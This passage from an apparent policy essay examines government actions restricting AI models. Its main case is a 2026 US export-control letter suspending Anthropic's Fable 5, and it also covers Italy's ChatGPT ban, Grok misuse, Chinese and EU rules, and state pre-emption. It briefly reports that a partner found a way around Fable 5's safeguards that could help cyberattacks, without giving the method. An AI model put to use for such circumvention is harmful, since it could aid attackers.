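Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

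Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power. The other is a regulation that allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about those services, but finds no precedent for using that ground to impose a worldwide restriction.

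Both grounds require an export, and a customer who uses a model over the internet probably does not receive one. The customer sends text and gets text back, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

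Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's possible reply that access could amount to handing over the technology. A foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the US a finished program isn't an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

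In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's authority more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers. The government's case was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, and weakest for ordinary users, who were nearly all of the people affected.

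### The reasons each side gave

The government published no findings. The public learned of its case mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose account Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused.

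Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, saying that the company had received only verbal evidence, that the weakness was narrow, and that other public models could find everything it exposed. Anthropic argued that new releases would practically stop if the government applied the same standard to every company. It later named Amazon researchers as the source of the report and said that its own tests of several less capable models supported its view.

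In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers at the same centre tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether this gap justified withdrawing the model.

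### What review was available

Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. The government's letter called for individual licences, an awkward procedure for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and the government had published no test for restoring access. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask who could restore access, on what criteria, and whether officials had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said that a letter imposing this kind of licence requirement doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which help review ordinary licence applications.

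A lawsuit faced a larger obstacle. People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary or unlawful decisions, but Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that review. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that the exemption makes such decisions effectively unreviewable.

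Customers could contest the order directly only in court. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose programmers include Canadians working in Canada, sued the government in Washington, DC, on June 23. It argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The 2021 ruling doesn't bind courts in Washington, and a claim that officials acted outside the statute altogether may survive where an ordinary claim would fail. But Legion might have had to argue against evidence it couldn't see, because a rule quoted by Visual Compliance (2020) lets the department show classified material to the judge alone. Fable 5 came back eight days after Legion sued, which probably left the court little to decide. Something similar happened in the first Robodebt lawsuit, when the Australian government recalculated the debt as zero.

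Anthropic did not join Legion's case, but it had already sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge on September 25, while a related case continued in the Ninth Circuit. The Washington court did rule on whether officials had acted reasonably. The export-control statute makes even such a ruling hard to obtain.

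### How the suspension ended

Lutnick eased the restrictions in stages. On June 26, he allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had been lifted. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change. S&P Global calls the change a partial reversal, perhaps because Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

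Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the same weights and a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. The country controls had ended, but they had led to an update that applied worldwide. A programmer in Lisbon might therefore find that Fable 5 handled fewer of her requests than in early June, because of an agreement between an American company and the American government.

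Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, faster warnings about ways around those safeguards, and computing power for tests. The president's executive order of June 2 had created a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But companies may reasonably question how voluntary the scheme is, since Kessler told the committee that they now knew his bureau had tools it could use if they didn't follow it.

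Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* compares the episode with the regulation of medicines. When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it must give written reasons based on grounds set by Congress, and the manufacturer can appeal within the agency and then in court. War on the Rocks proposes a narrow emergency power over AI, subject to written findings, strict time limits and judicial review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if the law provides a fair and transparent process.

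The best argument for a private letter is speed. If a weakness would help attackers, publishing the evidence could spread knowledge of it, and the model would stay available during a long hearing. These risks justify postponing the hearing until after the order takes effect, but not skipping it. An order could take effect at once and expire after 14 days unless an independent judge saw the evidence and extended the order. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so they would have needed an extension under this rule.

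### Italy, Grok and China

In 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority had already led to changes for users outside the country. At the end of March, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had not properly told people how it used their data, had no adequate legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on April 28. Italian users now had to confirm their age, people throughout Europe could object to the use of their data for training, and users everywhere had a new setting to keep their conversations out of training.

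The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment, comparing programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools to bypass the block rose. The ban gave the authority leverage over OpenAI but was much less effective at keeping determined users away from ChatGPT.

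In January 2026, people were using Grok, the AI model on the social network X, to make sexualised images from photographs of women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X then said it would stop Grok's account on the network, worldwide, from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. It also said it would block Grok from generating similar images of real people in places where such images were illegal. Journalists soon found that Grok's separate app could still produce such images.

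Even a perfect regional block would have left a serious gap, because it restricts the person making the image, who may live in a different region from the person in the photograph. A block on Indonesian users does little for a woman in Jakarta if a stranger in another country can edit her picture. A local rule works better when the user is also the person at risk, as when a chatbot encourages a user to harm themselves.

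China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, address that second kind of risk. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over if a user talked about suicide. Shortly before the final rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two companies would withdraw a feature for creating human-like characters. Removing a feature is often simpler than making it comply. People who used it harmlessly may lose it too, with no obvious way under the rules to get it back.

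### What the European Commission can order

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents from a provider and test the model, including through the API. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act.

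The Commission can act only for the EU market, so a provider could withdraw a model there and keep it elsewhere. Unlike the Commerce Department in June, the Commission must normally state its exact grounds, tell the provider how to challenge the measure, and allow at least ten working days for a response. It can skip the response period in an emergency, so a case like Fable 5's might begin much the same way in the EU. The provider would still be entitled to reasons and could go to the EU's courts.

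Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission if they think its developer has broken the rules. The software firm in the hiring example could do so if Google withheld information that the Act requires, but a complaint would not help if Google had complied fully and the firm just disliked the update.

A provider can also keep a product out of the EU without waiting for an order. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU versions of its Llama models that could process images, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. An open licence offered elsewhere is little use to European companies if its terms exclude them.

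### The American dispute over state laws

The US has no general federal law on AI, so states have written their own. Some require audits or let people appeal decisions. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Trump administration wants federal law to override, or pre-empt, many of these state rules.

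Congress has so far resisted overriding state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and told other agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states whose laws they found too burdensome. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override many state rules but leave room for others, such as general child-protection laws. Congress had not passed such a framework by early October 2026.

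An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the state rules remain in force unless Congress overrides them, a court strikes them down or the state changes them. A company that stops complying because the president objects to the law takes the risk that a court will uphold the law.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that a model served over the internet can't sensibly have 50 sets of rules, and that the strictest large state will end up setting the rules for everyone. This is a good reason for a single federal standard, but a weak one for cancelling state laws before that standard exists. The Fable 5 order also shows that federal control doesn't guarantee predictable rules. At Kessler's hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that major policies increasingly arrive through private letters to single companies.

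### The case for letting rules differ

Variation between jurisdictions can limit the damage from a bad update. In the earlier example, an update with a 3% flip rate made 27,000 correct decisions wrong. If the same cases came from ten regions of equal size, and only one had adopted the update, about 2,700 correct decisions would become wrong. The other nine regions could wait until somebody had found the fault. This works only if the regions differ in the part that fails. If all ten used the same new weights with different local instructions, a fault in the weights would be present in every region.

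Different rules also let researchers compare results. If one country requires a recruiter to read every CV near the cut-off and a similar country doesn't, their records could show how many wrongful rejections the requirement prevents. The comparison is less reliable the more the countries differ in other ways, such as in their job markets. It is more convincing if both keep the same records and one adopts the rule a few months before the other, because researchers can then check whether outcomes change in each country after the rule takes effect.

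Some questions have no single right answer for every community. As with the contested provisions that Beltoft and colleagues propose, this is a reason to vary rules about values, such as how a model should discuss assisted dying, but not rules that depend on facts. Chest pain, for example, is equally urgent everywhere, so a region that wants its medical chatbot to be less cautious should have to show that the change won't harm its patients.

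### What variation costs

The most obvious drawback is unequal protection. Two people rejected by the same model for the same reason may have different rights because they live on different sides of a border. That is true of most law, and removing the better protection wouldn't help the person who lacks it. But the inequality is harder to defend when a provider has already built a safeguard for one country and could offer it elsewhere at little cost. The setting that OpenAI gave all users in 2023 is a good example to follow in such cases.

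Local rules also cost money to follow, and much of that cost is the same for a small country as for a large one. Suppose a provider spends €3 million a year on testing, legal work and support for one national version, and earns €10 a year from each user after other expenses. It needs 300,000 users to break even. Germany could easily have that many, but Malta, with a little over half a million inhabitants, probably could not. The provider might leave Malta or serve it with a version designed for another country. Small countries can avoid this by agreeing on a common standard, as EU members have done, but each then has less choice over its own rules.

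Large providers can spread these costs over more customers than small ones. Rules that differ between jurisdictions to encourage variety could therefore drive out smaller competitors and leave more employers using the same few models. Shared test methods and a common format for records would reduce the costs without requiring every country to set the same limits.

The most serious objection to regional rules is that they can enable censorship. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages the overthrow of the state. The same kind of regional filter can block illegal images in one country and political criticism in another. A government can describe either rule as its community's choice, so it is more useful to ask whether the people living under the rule can find out that it exists, criticise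 it publicly, challenge it in an independent court and vote out those who made it.

A provider can help with the first of these by telling users when a local rule has changed or blocked an answer, and which law requires it. Without that notice, users can't tell a government's order from the company's own policy or an ordinary mistake. A government may also forbid the notice, and the provider then has to choose between offering a model that conceals its restrictions and withdrawing the service. Withdrawing protects the provider's principles but may deprive people of medical or educational help that has nothing to do with politics.

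Regional rules also make every later review harder. An employer that hires in several countries has to record the model version and which country's instructions and filters applied to each applicant, then repeat its audit for each combination that could change the results. It should also send test requests from every country where it operates, because monitoring for changes from Virginia may miss a filter that applies only in Ireland.

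Local rules can't protect a deployer from a decision made in the provider's home country. A hospital in Lyon could comply with every French and European requirement and still suddenly lose its model because of a letter from the US government to the provider. If the hospital can't interrupt the work that depends on the model, it needs a second model it has already tested on its own cases, preferably from a provider in another jurisdiction or with weights it holds itself.
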